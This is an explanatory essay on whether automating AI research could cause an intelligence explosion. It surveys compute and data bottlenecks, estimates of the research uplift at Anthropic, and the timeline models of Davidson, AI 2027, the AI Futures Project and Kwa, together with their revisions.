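In this example, automating more of the work helps far more than speeding up what AI already does. If AI did 99% of the work 100 times faster, the work as a whole would go about 50 times faster. If the share of the work that only people can do halved every year, the maximum speed-up would double every year.

The answer therefore depends largely on how fast that share shrinks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, which Chan and colleagues cite, presents a model of both software and hardware research. In it, fast enough automation of both could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. In models of this type, several feedback loops can together cause an explosion even if none is strong enough alone. For example, a more capable AI earns its company more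 money, which buys more chips and data for the next one. These loops take longer than software improvements because chip factories and data centres take years to build. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

AI may also help with only some of the methods that go into a model. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. If two steps in training use equal amounts of compute and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100, the total falls only by about half. Some methods also have little room left to improve. If low-level code already uses half of a chip's capacity, improving it can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model cheaper to run,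 and less with designing new kinds of network.

### Compute for experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas with experiments, which need compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* names the fixed amount of compute as one of two major obstacles to a software-only explosion. Experiments already take up much of the companies' compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

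How much this matters depends on whether extra thought can replace experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits total research effort. The table shows how much that effort grows if labour increases while compute stays fixed, assuming the two start out equally important.

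| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | 35 times | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no gain | no gain | no gain |

The top and bottom rows correspond roughly to two estimates from the same data. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected figures on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. Whitfill and Wu used how far the companies shifted from people to compute in response to estimate σ at 2.58, which makes the two inputs good substitutes.

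They then tried a different assumption. Useful experiments may have to grow with the best models, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Progress then depends on the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, not its raw compute. The cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages over the period. On this assumption the estimate of σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra experiments. Better software wouldn't help either, because it lowers the cost of the experiments and the frontier training run in the same proportion.

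The condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, growth accelerates whenever r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and labour and compute are equally important, r has to be above 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires new ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this requirement fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI's help.

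Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points, one for each company and year. They also assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. If the true ratio changed over the decade, both values of σ could be wrong, and the one near zero could be badly wrong.

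The bottleneck would ease if small experiments became better guides to large models. If researchers can predict a method's effect from a test at a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would take. Chan and colleagues note that some predictions from very small tests already work, and that AI researchers might find ways to improve them. They also accept that small tests may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, and think only more data can settle the question.

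The supply of compute could also grow more slowly than it has. Cunningham and colleagues list limited power, limited capital and political opposition as possible causes. Local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Methods that pay off only at larger scale

Even a company with enough compute for experiments might need larger training runs to benefit from better methods. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured the main innovations in small models and accounted for less than a hundredfold gain, even after allowing for innovations it hadn't tested. Multiplying the innovations' separate effects gave a 21.7-fold gain, but because they overlapped, the combined gain was only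 7.9-fold.

Much of the missing gain seems to come from methods whose advantage grows with scale. The main example is the transformer, which replaced an older network called the LSTM. In the experiments, the transformer's efficiency advantage rose from about 8 times to 29 times as the required model quality increased. When the results are extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the switch to transformers and a later change in how developers balance model size against training data make up 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The largest model they trained had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, so the extrapolation goes far beyond the scale they tested.

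If most software progress has been of this kind, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would make much less progress than past growth rates suggest. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by software quality, but software quality counts only up to the amount of compute. With 100 units of compute, raising software quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further, even to a million, adds nothing.

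They also reply that companies may have found methods that suit large models because the companies were building large models. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories do now. Past data can't show how much they would find, because the leading companies have never had to look for such methods.

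### Data

Language models learned most of what they know from text on the internet, and Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 this supply will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People can also write examples for a model to copy, but they may struggle to write useful ones for an AI that is better than they are.

AI systems can partly avoid this limit in mathematics, programming and much of AI research by learning from attempts that are checked automatically. This method is less suited to fields such as biology, so a shortage of data is more likely to restrict an intelligence explosion to certain fields than to prevent one.

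Experts disagree about how much software progress comes from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most of it does, through better filtering of internet text and heavy spending on material for later stages of training. Filtering looks like a one-off gain. Material for later training is easier to expand, and AI could help design the tasks that models practise on. They also cite a 2024 study that found that most software progress allows models to learn more from the same data. If so, data would be less likely to run short.

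### Training runs that take months

A company can't finish a training run in a tenth of the time by putting ten times as many researchers on it. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs can take three months or more. In their calculation of an explosion lasting 17 months, the last doubling of software quality takes about two weeks, so several doublings would have to happen in the time one such run takes.

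A company can reduce the delay from long training runs by continuing to improve the same model after its main training, since each improvement takes much less time than a new run. It can also shorten the run with more efficient methods. If training became eight times as efficient, a three-month run would take about eleven days, but the resulting model would be no better than the last one. To get a better model as well, the company would have to accept a longer run. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how tightly training time limits progress.

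### Why many researchers are worth less than fast ones

Redwood Research distinguishes serial labour uplift, which is like making every employee faster, from parallel uplift, which is like hiring more people similar to the current staff. Parallel uplift is worth much less, partly because some steps have to wait for others. Cotra describes a tenfold serial uplift as a "time warp bubble" in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could match it by hiring any number of people.

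This matters because AI's advantage so far lies mainly in the number of copies. Each additional copy would help less than the one before, so further gains would have to come from faster or better copies.

One experiment, described by Cunningham and colleagues, suggests how soon the benefit can run out. METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that hobbyists compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. For human contributors, each 1% of extra speed cost about $2,500 of labour, and their returns fell much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the agents quickly used up the easy improvements. The result comes from one task and a single agent run, and a better model might find harder improvements.

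### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Evidence from inside Anthropic bears on how much these limits slow progress now. METR estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Cotra uses this estimate to infer, in three steps, how much faster its researchers must be working.

1. AI causes the faster pace, and training compute is growing no faster than before. Because software is only one of the two factors in effective compute, software progress has to speed up by more than the total does. Cotra puts this at 2.5 to 3 times, then widens it to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate and AI's share of the change are uncertain.
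2. Labour and compute for experiments are equally important to software progress, with σ equal to 1, and only labour has accelerated. The speed-up in software is then the square root of the speed-up in labour, so researchers must be working 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, keeping it up takes more labour than reaching it did, which brings the labour uplift to roughly ten.

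Small changes to these assumptions make a large difference. If software normally provides two thirds of progress, as Redwood Research assumes, it has to advance 2.5 times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Redwood Research gives labour a weight of 0.55 in software progress and compute 0.45, so the required labour uplift is 5.3 before Cotra's last step. It also considers labour weights of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, and these would require uplifts of 3.7 and 21.

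METR's estimate of the pace matters as much. Cotra's first two steps would give a labour uplift of about 2 if Anthropic were improving its models only 1.3 times as fast as before, and 16 if it were improving them three times as fast. METR said neither pace would surprise it.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) challenges the assumption that only labour has accelerated. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in research compute. A company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute so that they don't have to wait for results. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic increased its research compute in step with the uplift, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half, and the labour uplift is also much smaller. If labour and research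 compute both grew 2.5 times, software progress would be 2.5 times as fast. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, so figures on how the company divides its chips could settle the question.

In April, Redwood Research guessed that the uplift at Anthropic was only about 1.55. If Cotra is right, either the uplift rose enormously in about six months or the earlier guess was far too low.

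Kwa worked in the other direction, using the eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic to estimate how much research has sped up. Kwa assumes that engineers used to spend half their time on code and that the rest of their work hasn't sped up. If σ between coding and other work is 1, research speeds up by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.83.

The uplift hardly changes with σ. If coding and other work are poor substitutes (σ = 0.5), engineers would move time from coding to the other work, so coding would have to be 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. The time saved would give an uplift of 2.75. If the two are good substitutes (σ = 2), engineers would spend most of their time coding, so coding would only have to be 4.8 times as fast, and the uplift would be 2.91. Kwa can also rule out the strictest bottleneck, in which each piece of code is useless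 without a fixed amount of other work, because sensible engineers would then never have produced more than twice as much code.

All this assumes that new code is as useful as old code. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code for similar tasks when they could use AI. Kwa's estimate falls to about 2 after correcting for this and for AI helping less with the most important code. A reader commenting on Kwa's analysis objected that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. Kwa's central estimate, which allows for such doubts, is about 2.5.

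Cotra's figure is four times as high. Part of the difference is timing, because Kwa used data from April to June and Cotra used METR's estimate for October. Kwa also counts only AI's help with programming. On Redwood Research's weights, an uplift of 2.83 makes software progress 1.77 times as fast and overall progress about 1.5 times as fast, which is within METR's range. So an uplift of about 3 is consistent with much of the evidence, while an uplift of 10 is right only if METR's central estimate is about right and research compute has not accelerated.

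### When the acceleration would sustain itself

A large labour uplift doesn't by itself make the acceleration self-sustaining. For that, Cunningham and colleagues require the product of three quantities to be above 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on capability > 1

Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes r, the return to research, equal to 1. They estimate the effect of software efficiency on capability at 6.5, so 1% more efficiency adds 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The effect of capability on research effort therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which gives their threshold of 15% per point.

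They compare this with the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from AI by the end of that period, which works out at 9% per point. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

Cotra's tenfold uplift falls short of that because it applies only to labour. On Redwood Research's weights, ten times the labour with the same compute gives only about 3.5 times the research effort. The average over many points also hides the recent rise, so the newest models could be closer to the threshold than the 9% suggests.

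The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which software efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure and leaving the others unchanged roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they estimate for recent progress. If efficiency instead grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, the rate that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests for the largest models, the threshold would be 18%. Their conclusion that the acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining therefore depends on the growth rate of software efficiency, which is one of the least certain numbers in the field.

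### Davidson's three links

Tom Davidson of Forethought, who co-wrote the model of software and hardware research with the economists, separates two questions that people often merge: how soon AI will fully automate AI research, and whether progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) finds that METR's work at Anthropic strongly supports earlier automation but only moderately supports continued acceleration afterwards. To explain why, he divides the feedback loop into three links.

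The link from capability to labour is much stronger than he had thought. A moderate rise on the capabilities index brought a large increase in quality-adjusted research labour. This is also the main reason to expect automation sooner, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster.

Compute could limit how much extra labour adds to total research effort. Davidson thinks the faster pace at Anthropic rules out the strictest version of this argument, in which extra labour achieves little unless compute also grows faster. This evidence is weaker if Tadepalli is right that research compute accelerated too. Davidson still thinks compute could become a serious limit later, and that progress without larger training runs could be slow if the best methods need scale. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but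 Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

The link from research effort to capability looks slightly stronger than before, because part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. The less of the speed-up someone attributes to AI, the more of it they should attribute to this stronger link.

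Davidson concludes that the feedback "could go either way" after full automation, and is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be. He expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even if it doesn't keep accelerating, and he thinks that is already more than society can handle.

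## Turning the model into dates and durations

To put a date on superintelligence, a forecaster needs a growth equation and estimates of how far apart the stages are, how much AI speeds up the work between them, and when the first stage will arrive. Four published models make these estimates in different ways, and all depend on numbers that nobody has measured well.

### Davidson's model: distance divided by speed

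In 2023 Davidson published a model of AI progress for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It measures the distance between stages in effective compute. Davidson assumes that developers with enough compute could have trained human-level AI with 2020 methods, and that better methods only reduce the compute they need. His median estimate of the compute needed with 2020 methods was 10³⁶ arithmetic operations, about 300 billion times as many as the largest training run at the time had used.

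Davidson's takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the tasks and could do it within a year if they made it a priority, whether or not any of them had started. Bostrom's takeoff runs from human-level AI to superintelligence, so it begins roughly where Davidson's ends.

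Davidson guessed that AI able to do 20% of the tasks would need 10³² operations, which leaves a 10,000-fold gap to human-level AI. The evidence for the size of this gap is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more increases of that size might cross the gap, which implies a gap of about 100,000-fold. Extrapolating from the link between brain size and IQ in people suggests only a hundredfold. He thought anything from tenfold to a hundred-millionfold was plausible.

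The speed depends on how fast three quantities grow:

effective compute of the largest training run = software quality × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson expected this product to grow about 3.2-fold a year on average without help from AI, so crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take eight years. A more detailed simulation, which included bottlenecks that the simple version left out, gave 12 years.

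AI's help cut this to five. If AI takes over half the tasks in research, people can put all their time into the other half, so research output at least doubles. If AI also does far more of its half than people used to, output could rise as much as eightfold in Davidson's equations. With 20% of tasks automated, output rises only 1.25-fold to twofold, and with 75% it rises fourfold to about sixtyfold. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late in the takeoff.

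Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. He then repeated them with a much lower median for the training compute that human-level AI requires.

| | Median requirement of 10³⁶ operations | Median requirement of 10³¹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Median date when AI could automate all cognitive tasks | 2043 | 2033 |
| Median takeoff, from 20% to 100% of tasks | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
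| 10th to 90th percentile of takeoff | 0.8 to 12.5 years | 0.5 to 6.1 years |

A lower requirement for human-level AI shortens takeoff in two ways. It limits how wide the gap can be, and it means that AI can do 20% of tasks while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips. A company could then cross much of the gap by using more of those chips at once. If the requirement stays the same, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings human-level AI sooner, because AI that can do 20% of tasks arrives earlier and starts to help.

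Davidson thought that superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI within a year. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quotes one of Davidson's calculations. If 20,000 researchers double software quality in two years, the doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If a doubling were 100 times harder by the time human-level AI arrived, it would take 4 million researcher-years. A company running 100 million AI researchers could still do that in less than a month, provided that they didn't duplicate one another's work or have to wait for experiments.

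Davidson's personal probabilities in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* allow for things the model leaves out, such as sudden jumps in ability and delays in putting AI to use. He gave takeoff a 25% chance of lasting less than a year and a 50% chance of lasting less than three years. Assuming the lower training requirement, those chances rose to 40% and 70%. The lower requirement now looks closer to the truth. According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson's model assumed, and with newer data it puts human-level AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

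### AI 2027: human-only years divided by a speed-up

In their takeoff forecast for *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need to get from each stage to the next without help from AI or larger training runs. They then divided that time by the speed-up AI would provide. A step that would take people ten years would take two years with a 5-fold speed-up, six months with a 20-fold speed-up, and about five weeks with a 100-fold speed-up.

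In practice the speed-up grows as AI improves. If it rises from 5-fold to 100-fold, growing by the same percentage with each equal step of work, the ten years of work take 7.6 months. The first half of the work takes 6.2 of those months and the second half 1.4. An error in the initial speed-up therefore affects the total time much more than an error in the final one.

The table applies this calculation to the central estimates in the *AI 2027* forecast.

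| Gap | Human-only time | Speed-up at start and end | Average speed-up | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 10 | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 64 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 594 | 1.9 months |

In total, 118 years of human work fit into about ten months.

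The 19-year figure is extrapolated from the previous step. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that AI would match a leading company's median researcher after the equivalent of ten years of research at the 2025 pace, and that people would need five more years to reach a superhuman AI researcher. That step would increase total research 1.5-fold, from 10 years to 15. The next gap is defined as twice as large, so total research has to grow 1.5-fold two more times, to about 34 years, which is 19 more than 15. If the earlier step took ten years instead of five, the same formula would give 60 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the earlier step was 1 to 25 years, which gives 2.3 to 380 years for the next one.

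The speed-ups are also largely guesses. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways nearly unlimited programming could help, such as catching bugs before they ruin an experiment. They multiplied their estimates for these to get 5.8, and settled on 5. For the superhuman AI researcher, they used three methods, which gave speed-ups of 417, 26 and 24. They thought 417 was too high and chose 25. The two lower results relied on informal polls and small surveys, including answers from eight acquaintances who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

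*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticises the forecast for this dependence on assumed speed-ups. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. The human-only times add up to well over a century, so the forecast of a takeoff in about a year is only as reliable as the assumed speed-ups. If each speed-up were half as large, the ten months would become twenty.

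Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that Amdahl's law would set a strict limit only if AI had to do the same tasks as human researchers. Suppose running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't make it faster. Progress could still more than double if AI chose much better experiments. This is a good answer to the claim of a fixed ceiling, but it means the forecast depends heavily on AI's research taste, and the evidence on that is mixed so far.

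Critics and forecasters also sometimes had different stages in mind. In a discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one participant was surprised to read that a superhuman AI researcher might have to beat people at nearly everything except vision. One of the forecasters replied that the stage covers everything researchers and engineers at AI companies currently do to make AI better at AI research. Someone who imagines a narrower set of skills would expect the stage to come sooner and bring a smaller speed-up.

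### Why forecasters sample ranges

The central estimates add up to about ten months, but the published median for the whole takeoff is about a year. Medians of separate steps don't generally add up to the median of the total, and the difference can be much larger than this.

Suppose there are two gaps, each equally likely to need 1, 10 or 100 years of human work. With a 20-fold speed-up, each takes 0.6, 6 or 60 months. The median total is about 61 months, because at least one gap takes 60 months in five of the nine equally likely combinations. That is about five times the 12 months given by adding the two middle values.

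The result also depends on whether the gaps are linked. If the same obstacle makes both slow, the only possible totals are 1.2, 12 and 120 months. The median is again 12 months, but the chance that the whole process takes ten years rises from one in nine to one in three.

Forecasters deal with this by drawing a random value for every input, calculating the result and repeating the process thousands of times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a range of outcomes and the likelihood of each. In the *AI 2027* forecast, if a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the median date for superintelligence is April 2028. The 80% range runs from June 2027 to after 2100, so the median alone leaves out a chance of about 10% that the process takes more than seventy years.

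The slow end of that range reflects some extreme inputs. For the last gap, the 80% range for human-only time is 2.4 to one million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the upper figure was probably too high, but found it conceivable that software progress would slow dramatically if training compute never grew. The range of dates is too narrow in another respect, because they treated the speed-ups as known. They also asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch about some of the gaps. For the gap between the superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher, the forecasters gave a median of one year, more than three times Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure.

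### The AI Futures Model

The takeoff forecast for *AI 2027* took the arrival of the superhuman coder as given, and a separate model estimated when that would be. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model, which also lets compute grow. It repeats four steps:

1. The effective compute of the best AI determines how much of the company's coding AI can do.
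2. Coding labour and compute for experiments together determine how many experiments the company can run.
3. The number of experiments, multiplied by research taste, gives total research effort.
4. Research effort improves the software, though each improvement is harder to find than the last. Better software and more training compute then raise effective compute.

To estimate when coding will be fully automated, the model extends the trend in METR's time horizons to the length an automated coder would need. After that, better coding gradually makes less difference because the company runs short of compute for experiments. The speed of takeoff then depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

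With the newer model's central settings, each doubling of the speed of research would take 20% longer than the one before if research taste were the only thing improving. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. The newer model's inputs are uncertain enough that doublings get shorter in 38% of its simulations. When they don't, AI can still reach superintelligence through growing compute, but more slowly.

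With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median date of late 2030 for the automated coder, with a 26% chance of superintelligence within one year after that and a 43% chance within three. Lifland then adjusted these results by judgement. The median for the automated coder moved to mid-2032, with a 10% chance of a date after 2085, to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a shortage of training data. But the chance of superintelligence within three years of the automated coder rose to 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. These adjustments are as large as many of the disagreements between forecasters.

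With median inputs, the new model predicted the superhuman coder would arrive at the end of 2031, about five years later than the equivalent *AI 2027* model. Roughly two of those years came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before that stage. The older model had left out diminishing returns to software research, and a bug had exaggerated AI's early contribution. Slower expected growth in compute and staff added about a year, and so did counting compute for experiments as a separate input. The AI Futures Project says these improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did.

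### How one assumption can move a date by 21 years

Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) points out that changing a single parameter of the AI Futures Model can move its forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the one before.

A simplified calculation shows why it has such a large effect. Suppose that AI can do four-hour tasks and that this time horizon must double 15 more times, to about 65 years of full-time work, to reach an automated coder. The first doubling takes six months.

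| Each doubling takes | Time for 15 doublings |
|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 4.0 years |
| The same time | 7.5 years |
| 5% more time than the last | 10.8 years |

After three doublings, the fastest and slowest cases differ by only about three months, so a few years of noisy data aren't enough to distinguish them reliably.

The AI Futures Project has a theoretical reason to expect doublings of AI's time horizon to get easier. If AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its time horizon is infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. But this argument doesn't show when growth becomes faster than exponential or by how much. Kokotajlo also tried an ordinary exponential trend, which moved his forecast for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034 with his other inputs unchanged. When he used the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent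 data, the exponential trend gave 2030.

The blogger titotal criticised an earlier version of this assumption in the *AI 2027* timelines model, where each doubling could take 10% less time than the last, starting from 4.5 months. At that rate, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon reaches infinity by then whether it starts at 15 minutes or a billionth of a second. AI's current ability therefore has little influence on the forecast.

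*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejects most of titotal's criticisms but acknowledges important limitations and "a few outright errors". With Lifland's inputs, fixing the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved the median for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The forecasters still denied that the model was bad, since the corrected version left a significant chance of earlier dates. However, a correction of more than two years is large for a forecast that originally put the event about two years away.

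The time horizon that an automated coder would need is just as uncertain. Kokotajlo asked whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough, or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. The two are about ten doublings apart, which would take six years at seven months per doubling, or more than three and a half years at METR's more recent pace of 129 days.

### Kwa's simpler model

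Kwa considered time horizons too poorly defined to settle that parameter, and built a model that doesn't use them. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and took about 15 hours to build and write up. Its main equation is a version of the growth equation:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is software quality, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help, and β sets how fast ideas get harder to find. People do only the tasks that AI can't, so at 50% automation each of those tasks gets twice as much human labour, and at 99% it gets 100 times as much. With Kwa's values for α, a hundredfold gain in labour makes software progress only about 1.6 to 5 times as fast, because compute stays the same.

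The share f rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve, but Kwa is very unsure how steep it is. Going from 50% to 73% automation might take 4.5 times as much effective compute, or 67 times as much. On the same curves, going from 50% to 99% takes between about 1,000 and 240 million times as much. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, as it does at the start of Kwa's model, the rise from 50% to 99% would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years.

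Kwa deliberately slowed progress in the model by assuming that AI never automates all of AI research, that doublings of the time horizon never get easier, and that extra work on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of work on the others. The model still gives a median of late 2032 for more than 99% automation. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high in most simulations. But the model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so it can't show how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

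Two inputs affect Kwa's date far more than the others: how steeply automation rises with effective compute, and how fast ideas get harder to find. Raising β to 0.9, near the top of its range, delays the median only to 2034. A date after 2036 requires pessimistic values for both inputs. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

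That conclusion is stronger than the model alone can support. Kwa drew each input from a fairly narrow range, calls the ranges "basically educated guesses", and puts little weight on the exact dates. One commenter found the model implausibly confident that 99% automation would come before 2040, and Kwa replied that their own overall view was less certain. Kwa also could not test the model on earlier years, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

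### Data, judgement and "vibes"

All four models combine measurements with guesses, and the guesses usually have more influence on the result.

| Model | Main inputs from data | Main inputs from judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Past returns to hardware and software research | Compute needed for human-level AI; size of the gap; future spending |
| *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, 2025 | Small surveys and polls of researchers | Human-only times; most of the speed-ups |
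| AI Futures Model, 2025 | METR's time horizons; how fast AI has passed through the human range on other measures | Horizon an automated coder needs; whether doublings get easier; AI's research taste at that stage |
| Kwa, 2026 | Recent growth in compute | Share of research automated now; how fast that share rises; how fast ideas get harder to find |

Some of these judgements have turned out badly. Davidson's model includes a moment when investors "wake up" to AI's potential and spending accelerates. He guessed that this would happen around 2034, which Alexander already thought was far too late when he reviewed the model on Astral Codex Ten.

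Alexander also worried more generally about the number of parameters in Davidson's model, which has sixteen main ones and about fifty others. A forecaster who gets a strange result will naturally reconsider some of them, and may stop only when the answer matches what people in the field already believe, which Alexander calls the current "vibes". Davidson's date of 2043 matched the views of the time very well. Alexander was less suspicious of the three-year takeoff because there was no common view for it to match. He also found that most parameter changes moved the date without removing the intelligence explosion. Removing it took extreme values for how well researchers can work in parallel or how easily AI can replace other inputs, or conservative values for all the parameters at once.

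The *AI 2027* forecasters accept that their models contain a lot of intuition, but they argue in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Publishing a model lets critics find specific errors, as titotal and Johnson did, which they could not have done with an unexplained hunch.

Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Kwa started from the AI Futures Model, which uses an approach to automation similar to Davidson's, and all three models rely on the same kind of growth equation. If AI research needs something that effective compute doesn't capture, such as the ability to learn continuously from experience, all three forecasts could be too early for the same reason.

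## Revising the forecast when new evidence arrives

The AI Futures Project published its first forecast dates in April 2025 and had revised them four times by November 2026, making them later once and earlier three times. It usually gave its reasons, so readers can see how much of each change came from new evidence about AI rather than from changes to its forecasting model.

### Four revisions in nineteen months

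The title of *AI 2027* makes its original forecast easy to misread. The scenario sets an intelligence explosion in 2027 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been the single most likely year for AGI, but that their medians were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, with 12% for all earlier years combined, 15% for 2028 and 10% for 2029. The total first passes 50% in 2029, so the median is two years later than the most likely year.

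The table lists dates that members of the team have given. Only dates for the same stage are comparable.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Stage | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder | mid-2032 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated coder | before 2030 (60% by January 2030) |
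| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | The whole team | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The December 2025 revision moved the forecast for full coding automation three to five years later, mainly because the team had improved its model. The new dates conflicted with Kokotajlo's intuition that an automated coder couldn't be more than five years away. According to the AI Futures Project, he decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model.

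About three months later, the team's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and moved Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. After new results from METR, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

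On a steady trend, the lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, which saves about six months at the new pace. The shorter doubling time saves another 15 months over ten doublings. Together these more than explain the shift, though the lower requirement was a judgement, not a measurement. Opus 4.6 also counted twice, once as a point on METR's curve and once as a reason to lower the requirement. That may be justified, since a model can be more useful than its time horizon suggests, but it makes the forecast unusually sensitive to one model.

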